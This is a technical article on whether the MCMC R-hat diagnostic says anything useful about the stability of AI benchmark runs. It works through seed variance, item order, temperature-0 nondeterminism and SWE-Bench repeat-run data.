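Runs are not guaranteed to share a limiting distribution either. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence repeatedly, each time seeing only the latest version, so the sentences form a Markov chain. With greedy decoding, the chains typically ended in a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, kept switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling delayed such repetition. The sentences a chain ends up with can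 depend on the starting sentence, and a chain that alternates forever has no limiting distribution.

R-hat would not detect the alternation. If we code the two sentences as 0 and 1 and take two chains of 50 draws, each chain has a mean of 0.5, so B is 0 and R-hat is √(49/50) = 0.99, or about 0.98 after splitting. This is fine if one needs only the long-run average, which does settle, but it would be wrong to conclude that the next sentence no longer depends on the last.

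Repeated revision of an answer has a simpler structure. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) models it as a Markov chain with two states, correct and incorrect. If each revision turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability 0.2 and a right one into a wrong one with probability 0.1, the answer is correct 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds, of the time in the long run. Each revision multiplies the influence of the first answer by 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, so about 3% of it is left after ten revisions. An evaluator could use R-hat here largely as intended, starting some chains from a right answer and others from a wrong one. A pass would still not mean that the answers are good, because if the two probabilities were swapped, the chains would converge just as quickly to being right a third of the time.

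### Agents that discuss or remember

In multi-agent simulations, the state is everything the agents wrote in the last round. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents with different personas discuss contested political topics for ten rounds. In the basic version, each round's texts depend on the past only through the previous round. The researchers ran three seeds for each of 36 combinations of model, topic and communication network and sorted the outcomes into five classes, from full consensus to lasting diversity. All three seeds ended in the same class in only 8 of the 36 combinations.

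In this experiment, unlike in a benchmark run, the seed also determines which persona holds which opinion and, in two of the three types of network, who reads whom. But every discussion starts with 12 agents on each side and one neutral agent, so the group's average opinion is always the same at the start. This is a sensible way to avoid favouring one side, but it means the starting averages are not dispersed. Testing whether the effect of the starting point fades would require some groups that start out leaning heavily one way and others that start out leaning heavily the other way.

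Fadel and colleagues also ran each set of agents alone, with every agent rereading only its own last reply. The variance of opinions across agents fell from 0.573 to 0.315 between the first and second rounds, then stayed between 0.31 and 0.33, so one round of warm-up would be enough for this measure. In the groups, the variance kept falling after the second round.

An agent that keeps notes between benchmark items is more like these solo agents than like an agent in an ordinary benchmark run. Its result on item 18 may depend on what it wrote after item 17, so the order of the items matters and an early accident can affect the rest of the run. Starting several copies of the agent with different notes would be a reasonable equivalent of dispersed starting points. The runs might still never become stationary, since an agent with useful notes should keep getting better.

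### Training runs with different seeds

Training also proceeds in dependent steps, because each update starts from the weights that the last one produced. The training seed sets the initial weights, so runs with different seeds start from different points. However, the outputs that an evaluator would compare are nearly the same for all freshly initialised models, which give roughly equal probability to every possible next token.

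In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel followed the consequences through training. They compared five seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at checkpoints (saved copies of the model) throughout training. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities for the next token and grows as the probabilities differ. They found four phases:

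| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Almost unchanged | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Starting to use the preceding text |
| From 2,000 | Slowly rises again in larger models | Using context more effectively |

The models' predictions improved throughout, even while predictions from different seeds were diverging. High agreement at step 256 therefore meant only that every model had learned the same word frequencies. On a test with two options per question, models that have learned nothing would all score near 50%, and item-level R-hat would be close to 1.

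The smallest models agreed across seeds about as much at the end of training as at the beginning. Agreement also varied between words, which an average doesn't show. The seeds agreed well on common words and grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they ended up further apart than before training. Split R-hat would also wrongly indicate instability if applied to scores from successive checkpoints. Five seeds that improved identically would fail the test because their later scores would be higher than their earlier ones.

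Late agreement between runs can also be a bad sign, because they may have converged on a worse result. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a language model on text from its predecessor for ten generations, starting from the same base model each time. One series began with natural text and the other with artificial, extremely regular text. They scored how closely the form of the sentences followed their meaning. The score peaked in the third generation, at 0.47 for the natural start and 0.54 for the artificial one, then fell to 0.31 and 0.33 by the tenth.

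### R-hat on a model fitted to evaluation data

In papers about AI evaluation, R-hat usually describes the sampling used to fit a statistical model, not repeated evaluation runs. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) studied whether language models that rate other models' answers from 1 to 5 rate the same answer differently when they can also see other respondents' answers. To combine the ratings, they fitted a Bayesian model with parameters for answer quality, each judge's strictness and each judge's reaction to the other responses. For the reaction parameters, R-hat was at most 1.008 and the smallest effective sample size was 374, slightly below the 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend.

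The draws in these chains are simulated parameter values, and every chain uses the same ratings. R-hat therefore checks whether the sampler has converged to the model's posterior, and a second round of ratings could look very different without affecting R-hat. The experiment included three generation runs with different seeds, but their results are part of the data, so R-hat does not compare them.

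Guerra and colleagues tested the ratings separately, using answers they knew to be right or wrong. The judges gave correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time without the answer key, compared with 97.5% with it. On average, they rated correct answers 1.59 points higher than wrong ones without the key and 3.30 points higher with it. The judges had rated the experiment's own answers without a key, so its R-hat was good even though the ratings were a rather weak measure of quality.

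A high R-hat on a fitted model is not evidence that an evaluation is unstable. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits a model of decision-making to choices made by language models. In 4 of its 20 fits, some parameters had an R-hat above 1.01. The data contained little information about these parameters, and the one that mattered for the paper's question had an acceptable R-hat in every fit. The high values could occur even if the language models repeated their choices exactly.

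One search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that computes R-hat with evaluation seeds as the chains. The search used only one wording, so such a study may still exist.

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, considered R-hat for a related purpose and decided against it. They had a language model rewrite each text in 11 steps, changing one concept at a time, to cover more combinations of concepts. They write that multi-chain diagnostics are "not directly applicable" because each original text has only one chain. Splitting each chain would give two halves to compare, but each half would have only about five steps. Instead, they tracked how much each step changed the overall distribution of concept combinations. This change shrinks anyway as the collection grows, so they compared it with two extremes,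 every new text adding a new combination and every new text repeating an old one. The measured curve began near the first extreme and approached the second.

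## What the formula returns when applied to evaluation scores

Unlike draws from a Markov chain, the results in an ordinary evaluation are independent, and every run uses the same items. The algebra below shows how these two differences change R-hat's values and how strict or lenient they make the usual cut-offs. The derivations and figures are new calculations from the formula unless a source is named.

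### R-hat as a rescaled F ratio

Analysis of variance is the standard way to test whether several groups have the same mean. Its test statistic, F, is the variance between the groups divided by the variance within them, scaled so that F is about 1 when the groups do not differ. If the chains are the groups, F is simply B/W, a connection that Moins and colleagues also point out. Dividing the R-hat formula through by W gives

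R-hat² = (N − 1)/N + F/N = 1 + (F − 1)/N.

This is the formula in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* with F in place of B/W.

For independent draws from one normal distribution, R-hat² averages about 1 at practically any sample size. F has a mean of k/(k − 2), where k = M(N − 1). With four chains of ten draws, k = 36, so F averages 1.06 and R-hat² averages 1.006. With 1,000 draws per chain, R-hat² averages 1.000.

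A passing R-hat does not show that the evaluator has collected enough data. Suppose a system solves every item with probability 0.5. Four runs on 50 items and four runs on 5,000 items would both give an R-hat of about 1, but the standard error of a single run's score is 7.1 percentage points in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

With Markov chains, a low R-hat does say something about precision, because R-hat² is approximately 1 + M/ESS. For independent draws, this approximation breaks down. Vats and Knudson start from the more exact relation

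R-hat² = (N − 1)/N + M/ESS

and then round (N − 1)/N up to 1. For four Markov chains of 1,000 draws with a combined ESS of 400, the rounding adds 0.001 while M/ESS is 0.01, so it does little harm. But if the draws are independent, ESS is just MN, the total number of draws, and M/ESS is 1/N. This is exactly as large as the amount that the rounding adds. In the unrounded relation the two terms cancel and R-hat² is 1, whatever N is.

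For four chains of ten independent runs each, the approximation predicts an R-hat of 1.05, but the formula gives about 1.00. The error is worse when an evaluator uses the approximation to estimate ESS from R-hat. An observed R-hat of 1.001 would give about 2,000 effective draws from 40 runs.

The −1/N also makes false alarms less common. For eight converged half-chains with 50 effective draws each, Moins and colleagues' version of R-hat, which omits the −1/N, exceeds 1.01 about a third of the time. The standard formula exceeds 1.01 only about 5% of the time if those draws are independent, so 1.01 happens to be roughly a 5% test at the minimum of 50 per half-chain that Vehtari and colleagues recommend.

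### Item-level R-hat on shared items

Item 17 is the same question under every seed, so two runs resemble each other more than two independent samples of items would.

The variance within a run, W, has two sources. Some items are easier than others, and the system may solve an item in one attempt and fail it in the next. The share of W that comes from differences in difficulty between items, c, is the intraclass correlation with items as the groups. It is 1 if each item gets the same result on every attempt and 0 if all items are equally hard.

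Repeating a run on the same items leaves their difficulty unchanged, so chance alone gives the run's score a variance of only (1 − c)W/N. Now suppose that the seeds also have true effects, meaning differences that would remain if the evaluator could repeat each seed's run many times and average the scores. If these effects have a standard deviation of s, the scores have a variance of s² + (1 − c)W/N. Multiplying by N gives B, and dividing by W gives F:

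F = Ns²/W + 1 − c.

Substituting this into the formula for R-hat gives, on average and approximately,

R-hat² = 1 + s²/W − c/N.

Training seeds can have true effects because each one produces a different model. A new sampling seed only draws new answers from the same model, so it normally has no true effect. When seeds have no true effect, s is 0 and R-hat² averages 1 − c/N, which is slightly less than 1 however noisy the scores are.

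*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured c on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. Sixteen models ran five times on each problem with each of two prompts, mostly at temperature 0.3. With the more detailed prompt, c ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the 14 models with consistent settings, with a median of 0.74. These values come from one benchmark at a fairly low temperature. Zhou and colleagues expect higher temperatures or more items of middling difficulty to increase the noise between runs, which would lower c.

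With these values and no true seed effects, item-level R-hat would average between 0.995 and 0.997 for every model. Values above 1.01 would be negligibly rare, so every model would pass, but this result would not reflect the uncertainty in the scores or the ranking. GPT-4.1's score of 59.6% had a 95% interval about 18 points wide for new problems of the same kind, and about 4 points wide for repeated runs on the same 99 problems. Zhou and colleagues also could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking at the 95% level.

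### How far apart seeds must be to fail

For a benchmark with many items, c/N is negligible and R-hat² is about 1 + s²/W. At an average score of 50%, W is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. R-hat reaches 1.01 when s²/W is 0.0201, so

s = √(0.0201 × 0.25) = 0.071,

or about 7 percentage points. Four seeds with this standard deviation would typically span about 15 points between the best and the worst. R-hat reaches 1.1 when s²/W is 0.21, which requires a standard deviation of about 23 points. (This becomes 21 if one allows for W shrinking as the seeds' scores spread out.) At an average score of 90%, W is only 0.09, and 1.01 corresponds to about 4 points.

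If three of four seeds get the same score and the fourth gets a lower one, the gap has to be about 14 points before R-hat reaches 1.01. Most evaluators would notice a gap that large without any statistic.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview ten times on 500 items at temperature 1.0. The scores averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. W is about 0.215 and B is 500 × 0.01² = 0.05, so F is 0.23 and item-level R-hat is 0.9992. If the seeds had no true effects, this F implies that c was about 0.77, close to the median in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

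The same model averaged 20.4% at temperature 0. If an evaluator treated an average run at each temperature as one chain, the two scores would have a variance of 0.11²/2 = 0.00605 and W would be 0.189. R-hat would be √(1 − 1/500 + 0.00605/0.189) = 1.015. A drop of 11 points, about a third of the score, would fail a cut-off of 1.01 but pass one of 1.05 or 1.1.

Item-level R-hat is this lenient because each item is scored 0 or 1, so results on individual items vary enormously. Vehtari and colleagues use 1 − 1/R-hat² when estimating how strongly the draws within a chain are correlated. In item-level R-hat, it is roughly the share of the total variance that lies between seeds, which is 2% at a cut-off of 1.01 and 17% at 1.1. Even 2% is a lot of variance for a seed to cause, because the total also includes all the differences between easy and hard items.

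Adding items does not make R-hat more sensitive to true seed effects. Suppose that s is 3 points at an average score of 50%, with c at 0.74. On 500 items, F averages 2.1 and R-hat is about 1.001. On 50,000 items, F averages about 180, which would be overwhelming evidence of a seed effect in an analysis of variance, but R-hat rises only to 1.002 because dividing F − 1 by N cancels the extra evidence. This makes sense for Markov chains, where the user wants to know whether the remaining differences are small compared with the width of the posterior, but an evaluator usually wants to compare them with the gap between two models.

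The versions of R-hat based on ranks and on distances from the median don't help here either. If every draw is 0 or 1, ranking replaces these with two other numbers, and R-hat does not depend on which two numbers represent success and failure. Taking distances from the median leaves the zeros and ones as they are, or swaps them if the runs solved more than half of the items. Both versions therefore give the same value as the plain formula, except that the version based on distances is undefined when the runs solved exactly half of all items, because every draw is then 0.5 from the median.

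### A false alarm from the order of the items

Splitting makes item-level R-hat much more sensitive, but often to the order of the items rather than to instability in the results. Suppose a benchmark lists its easier items first, and a system solves 80% of the first half and 40% of the second half. All four seeds score 60%, and the system's ability stays the same throughout each run.

Plain R-hat is about 1, because the seeds' scores agree. After splitting there are eight half-chains, four with a mean of 0.8 and four with a mean of 0.4. Each is 0.2 away from the overall mean, so the variance of the eight means is 8 × 0.04/7 = 0.0457. The variance within a half is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the easy items and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the hard ones, so W is 0.20. For a long list of items,

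split R-hat = √(1 + 0.0457/0.20) = 1.11.

If one half of a run has harder items than the other, a perfectly stable system can fail even the old cut-off of 1.1. When the average score is 50%, a gap of about 13 points between the halves is enough to fail the 1.01 cut-off. Item order can also hide a real change. If the second half has easier items but the system gets worse midway through the run, both halves may end up with the same score.

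An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by putting the items in random order. With 500 items, an average score of 50% and a c of 0.74, the difference in difficulty between two random halves has a standard deviation of about 4 points. With 100 items it is about 9 points, so chance can still produce a noticeable gap. Drawing a separate order for each seed is therefore better than using one random order for all of them.

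The evaluator has to shuffle the items before the run, and the system has to process them in that order. Shuffling the results afterwards would remove the false alarm, but it would also mix early and late results, so the split could not detect a change during the run. Hosted models may not process items in order. Zhou and colleagues sent their requests in batches and note that the providers' processing order is unknown. Splitting results like these would compare two parts of the item list, which may not match earlier and later parts of the run even if the list was shuffled.

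Comparing results on the same items also removes the effect of difficulty. One way to do this is to subtract each item's average over all seeds from its individual results and calculate R-hat from the remainders. Easy and hard items then both average zero. The subtraction also removes most of the variance within a run, which makes R-hat more sensitive to differences between seeds. With four seeds, a c of 0.74 and an average score of 50%, true seed effects of about 3 points bring R-hat to 1.01, compared with about 7 points without the subtraction.

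However, subtracting each item's average can also remove real drift. If every seed uses the same order, item 400 always comes late in the run. When the system gets worse over time, the score on item 400 is lower in every run, so its average is lower too and the subtraction removes the decline. With a different random order for each seed, item 400 comes early in some runs and late in others, so most of the decline remains after the subtraction.

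A simpler solution, though it takes more compute, is to run the whole list twice for each seed. The split then falls between the two passes, so both halves contain the same items.

### Whole runs as draws

In score-level R-hat, each draw is the score of a complete run, so differences between items no longer contribute to W, and W is much smaller. At an average score of 50%, results on individual items have a standard deviation of 50 points, whereas the scores of complete runs of a large benchmark may differ by only one or two points.

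Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs on each of four machines, and runs on one machine have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Three machines have the same true average and the fourth is 3 points lower. W is 1.5² = 2.25. The variance of the four true averages is 3²/4 = 2.25, and the noise in a mean of ten runs adds 2.25/10 = 0.225, for a total of 2.475. So

R-hat = √(9/10 + 2.475/2.25) = √2 = 1.41.

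If one seed scored 3 points below three others on a long benchmark with an average score of 50%, item-level R-hat would be about 1.0004. The same 3-point gap can produce an alarming R-hat or one too close to 1 to notice, depending only on what the evaluator uses as a draw.

But this sensitivity causes many false alarms. Even if all four machines are identical, their ten-run means vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5/√10 = 0.47 points. R-hat stays below 1.01 only if the observed standard deviation of the four means is below 0.52 points. That limit is barely above the variation expected by chance, so identical machines fail the test about a third of the time.

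The exact rate comes from the F distribution. With N = 10, an R-hat above 1.01 means that F is above 1 + 0.0201 × 10 = 1.201. For four chains of ten independent, normally distributed scores, this has a probability of 32%. The rates for other lengths, all with four unsplit chains, are:

| Runs per chain | False alarms at 1.01 | False alarms at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 15% |
| 10 | 32% | 4% |
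| 20 | 25% | Below 1% |
| 80 | 5% | Practically none |

These false-alarm rates do not depend on the run-to-run standard deviation, because it cancels out of F. A benchmark whose scores vary by 0.1 points between runs has the same rate as one whose scores vary by 5 points.

With ten runs per chain, the old cut-off of 1.1 works much better than the stricter 1.01. It rarely gives a false alarm, yet it would almost always detect the machine that is 3 points lower. A machine that is 1.5 points lower has an expected R-hat of about 1.12, and the test would detect it roughly half the time. Reducing the false alarm rate at 1.01 to 5% would take about 80 runs per chain, or 320 complete runs of the benchmark. An evaluator with that many runs would probably look at the averages directly.

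Splitting makes false alarms more frequent. It turns four chains of ten runs into eight half-chains of five, and R-hat then exceeds 1.01 about 39% of the time and 1.1 about 8% of the time when nothing is wrong.

With chains this short, the version of R-hat the software uses also matters. Margossian and colleagues changed the numerator of the formula so that R-hat² is 1 + F/N instead of 1 + (F − 1)/N. Unlike the standard version, theirs cannot fall below 1. The change is barely noticeable with 1,000 draws per chain, but with four chains of ten runs drawn from the same distribution, their version averages about 1.05 and exceeds 1.01 about 90% of the time. A reported score-level R-hat of 1.05 could therefore indicate a small difference between the chains in one program and only the expected amount of noise in another.

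### Output that never varies

If a system always gives the same answers, every run within a chain has the same score and W is 0. As with the stuck coin-flip chains, R-hat is then infinite if the chains differ and undefined if they agree.

Zero within-seed variance is less unusual than it sounds. When R-hat is calculated across items, it occurs only if every seed solves either all of the items or none of them, as might happen on a benchmark that has become too easy. But an evaluator might also repeat each item many times and calculate a separate R-hat for it, to find out which items cause the instability. In Zhou and colleagues' data, an average of 79.7% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so for most items the formula would have no variance to divide by.

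Zhang, Bashizade and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Application End-Point Results*, needed a rule for this when they tested specialised hardware for Markov chain Monte Carlo. One task was to estimate the depth of every pixel in a scene from two photographs, and they calculated R-hat for each pixel from ten runs. To save space and power, the hardware rounds small probabilities down to zero, which left many pixels stuck at one value once the chain had settled. Across the three scenes, between 26% and 45% of pixels were stuck, compared with at most about 4% in the ordinary software version.

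They count a pixel as converged if W and B are both 0, meaning every run gave the same constant value. If W is 0 but B is not, each run stayed constant but the runs did not all have the same value, so the pixel has not converged. For all other pixels, they apply an R-hat cut-off of 1.1. By this rule, more than 99.5% of the pixels without variance on the hardware had converged.

An evaluator could apply the same rule to deterministic scores. If four machines all solve 310 of 500 items in every run, the result passes. If one of them always solves 311 instead, the result fails as clearly as it would if that machine always solved 400.

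Other software, such as the posterior R package, returns NA (not available) if all draws within any chain are the same, according to the package's help page *Rhat convergence diagnostic*. It does so because constant draws might come from a quantity that really is constant or from a sampler that is stuck. A reply in the Stan forum thread *Largest Rhat is NA when one parameter is fixed to a constant* gives the example of a program that records a 1 when an unknown quantity is above zero and a 0 otherwise. If the quantity is almost certainly above zero, every draw may be a 1, even though a longer chain would eventually include a 0.

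An item in an evaluation has the same ambiguity. If a system solves an item 87% of the time, it has about an even chance of solving it in all five runs. Zhang and colleagues' rule would then count the item as perfectly stable, while the R package would return NA. Returning NA seems right when there are only a few runs and the system samples its answers at random. If the evaluator has good reason to think the system is deterministic, Zhang and colleagues' rule is more useful, because NA would also hide consistent disagreement between two machines.

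Neither rule covers a system that is almost deterministic. Suppose one machine solves 310 of 500 items in nine runs and 311 in the tenth, while another solves 311 in nine runs and 310 in the tenth. Measured in items, the within-machine variance W is 0.1. The two means differ by 0.8, so their variance is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. R-hat is √(0.9 + 0.32/0.1) = 2.02, which looks like a serious failure, but the average scores differ by less than one item in 500.

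## Experiments that repeat one evaluation many times

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at the issues in SWE-Bench-Verified to measure how much a coding agent's score varies when its setup stays the same. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further as a coding agent; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model with 123 billion parameters. Each model worked inside two scaffolds, which are programs that carry out the model's commands and return the results. The researchers wrote one scaffold, nano-agent. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it in training. Each of the six pairings attempted all 500 issues ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0.

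The table gives the average score over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs, in percent:

| Model (recommended temperature) | Scaffold | At the recommended temperature | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
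| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that standard deviation, two single runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. A 2-point improvement based on one run of each agent is therefore very weak evidence that one agent is better.

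Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs per agent would be enough. For a true difference of Δ points and a standard deviation of σ, a test at the 5% level detects the difference 80% of the time if the number of runs is at least

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)².

With σ at 1.5, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a normality test, although the researchers note that the test is weak with only ten runs. The formula also accounts only for noise from repeating the same 500 issues, so a difference detected on them might still disappear on new ones.

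Temperature 0 did not make the scores more repeatable. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairings and the same in the other two. The variance was about 1.5 times as large on average, but with ten runs per configuration this difference could plausibly be chance.

Temperature 0 did make the attempts diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56, and for Qwen3-32B it moved from 9 to 32. Even so, the first difference always came within the first 1% of the attempt. In one example, Qwen3-32B tried twice at temperature 0 to change a part of Django, a framework for building websites, and the two attempts were identical for 93 tokens. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program.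 In the other, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the issue.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to have noisier scores, because an early difference has more time to build up. This is reasonable, but they do not test it by comparing short attempts with long ones. In their data, later divergence was not associated with steadier scores.

### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

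The two Django attempts diverged before either had used a tool, so the difference must have come from the model's calculations. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 is rounded to 1,000 each time. But 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,008, which is rounded to 1,010. A language model computes its probabilities using many long sums. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one is more probable.

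The order of additions can change between two identical requests mainly because server load varies, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests arrive. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so someone else's request can change the rounding in yours. The article argues against the popular explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because a model's calculation usually contains no addition whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

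The company tested this by asking a large Qwen model for 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the standard software produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical when the software used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

A private server alone does not eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own machines and used Devstral-2 through its developer's hosted service. At temperature 0, the standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points on their own machines and 1.6 to 1.7 points on the hosted service. When several agents work at once on a private server, their requests can also share a batch.

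Setting a sampling seed does not fix the output either. At temperature 0 there are no random draws for the seed to control, so the three "seeds" in *VANTAGE-Bench* were, as far as sampling goes, three repetitions. Above temperature 0, a seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. Suppose the software chooses token A whenever the random number is below A's probability. If the random number is 0.60000, the software chooses A when rounding leaves A's probability at 0.60001, but another token when rounding leaves it at 0.59999. The seed also has to reach the program that draws the tokens. Setting a seed in a script that only sends requests to a server leaves the server's draws as random as before.

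LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a solution to both problems in SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers. The solution combines the fixed order of addition with a separate seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable even above temperature 0. The average slowdown is about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version.

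A mode that makes a model's output identical across runs can still give an inaccurate score. If Qwen3-32B had run in such a mode in R2E-Gym and the tools had behaved identically each time, all ten runs would have had the same score. That score could have been 19.8% or 25.2%, the lowest and highest of the ten actual scores, and repeating the run would not have shown the evaluator that it was unusually low or high.

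When a language model grades a benchmark's answers, the grading adds its own noise. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that a model's verdicts can change between repeated calls at temperature 0. SWE-Bench-Verified avoids this noise because automated tests decide whether an issue counts as solved.

### R-hat for the agent with the noisiest scores

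Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 had the largest standard deviation of the twelve configurations, 1.8 percentage points around an average of 22.3%. Its worst run solved 99 of the 500 issues and its best solved 126, a spread of 5.4 points.

For item-level R-hat, each run is a chain of 500 zeros and ones. The between-chain variance B is 500 × 0.018² = 0.162, and the within-chain variance W is about 0.223 × 0.777 = 0.173. Their ratio F is 0.94, so

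R-hat = √(1 + (0.94 − 1)/500) = 0.9999.

This configuration's R-hat passes every cut-off in use, even though the best run solved over a quarter more issues than the worst. At this average score, R-hat would reach 1.01 only if the standard deviation between runs were about 6 points. The other eleven configurations also pass, with R-hat values between 0.9992 and 0.9997.

Calculating split R-hat would require the outcome of each of the 5,000 attempts and their order, but the paper reports only averages, standard deviations and ranges.

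Score-level R-hat would need only the ten scores in chronological order, split into two chains of five. But with so few scores, R-hat would exceed 1.1 about 19% of the time and 1.01 about a third of the time even if the agent had not changed.

### Different items behind the same average

Two runs can have the same score but solve quite different items. To measure this, Bjarnason and colleagues report pass^5, the probability that an agent solves an item five times out of five, and pass@5, the probability that it solves the item at least once in five attempts. They estimate both from the ten runs by averaging over every possible set of five runs. For example, an item with eight successes in ten attempts contributes 0.22 to pass^5, because 56 of the 252 possible sets contain only successes.

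DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 solved 34.4% of the issues per attempt, or 172 in an average run. It solved only 15.5% (about 78) on all five attempts, and 52.9% (about 264) on at least one. More than half of the issues it solves in an average run are therefore ones it would fail at least once in five attempts.

These figures also give an idea of how much two runs overlap. Zhou and colleagues describe each item's chance of success with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The probability of five successes in a row is then

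α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+4)/(α+β+4).

The α and β that match DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% and 15.5% imply that about 56% of the variance in item results comes from differences in difficulty. Matching 52.9% instead of 15.5% gives 62%. If the share is about 60%, two runs would disagree on roughly 90 of the 500 issues. Even if both runs solved exactly 172 issues, each would solve about 45 that the other failed.

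Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent. It solved an average of 63.5% of the issues per attempt, with 49.1% solved in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one. By the same calculation, two of its runs would have different outcomes on about 65 issues.

None of this affects item-level R-hat, because the formula uses only each run's average and spread, and when each result is 0 or 1, the average determines the spread. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, R-hat is 0.9995. R-hat is enough if the evaluator needs only the average, but predicting whether the agent will fix a particular bug again requires results for each item.

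### Rankings that change between runs

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested eight models three times each on 105 mathematics problems. They gave the problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, at temperature 0.7. They then compared the ranking from each single run with the ranking from all three runs.

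At least one pair of models changed places in 10 of 12 "slices", which are apparently the three single runs in each of four settings (two languages × two prompts). A slice counts if just one of the 28 possible pairs swaps, and many of the eight models had similar scores, so the result does not mean that rankings were close to random. Using one run instead of three did not change any decision about which models differed significantly from the best one, Grok-4.

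The three-run ranking is also a rather weak ground truth, because it includes the run it is supposed to check and is itself noisy. The paper says that averaging three runs removes the inversions, but this is true by construction, since the three-run ranking cannot differ from itself.

The noise was large enough to explain frequent swaps in rank. The paper reports a standard error of 2.88 points for a single run. If two models each have this standard error and their true scores differ by 2 points, the weaker one scores higher in about 31% of single-run comparisons.

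Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also report that averaging three runs reduced the standard error by only 5%, to 2.73 points. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the error falls roughly with the square root of the number of runs, which would cut it by 42%, to about 1.7 points. The reported figures look more like the standard deviation of a single run, estimated from different numbers of runs. An average intraclass correlation of 0.68, with problems as the groups, also implies a single-run standard deviation of roughly 2.7 points. If so, the repetitions improved precision far more than the paper reports.

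With 105 problems and these figures, item-level R-hat would typically be about 0.997 and give no hint of such swaps.

How often individual answers changed depended a lot on the model, so the noise measured in one model may not match the noise in another. Grok-4 switched between right and wrong on about 10% of the problems over three runs, and the GPT-4 models on about 35%. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 across combinations of model, language and prompt.

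### New test sets for every seed

The experiments above used the same items in every run. *DERELAB* instead generated a new test set from each of 20 seeds and tested eight models on every set. Each set had 30 conversations for each of two kinds of reasoning. Each model's score on each kind of reasoning had a standard deviation between 2.4 and 5.4 points across the seeds.

The intraclass correlation of 0.949 is high mostly because the 16 combinations of model and reasoning type have very different average scores, from 46.7% to 93.2%. On the easier kind of reasoning, five models averaged between 89.3% and 93.2%. The intraclass correlation for these five alone, calculated from their published averages and standard deviations, is just under 0.2. Their noise per test set is typical of the whole experiment, but a single test set is little evidence of how they rank.

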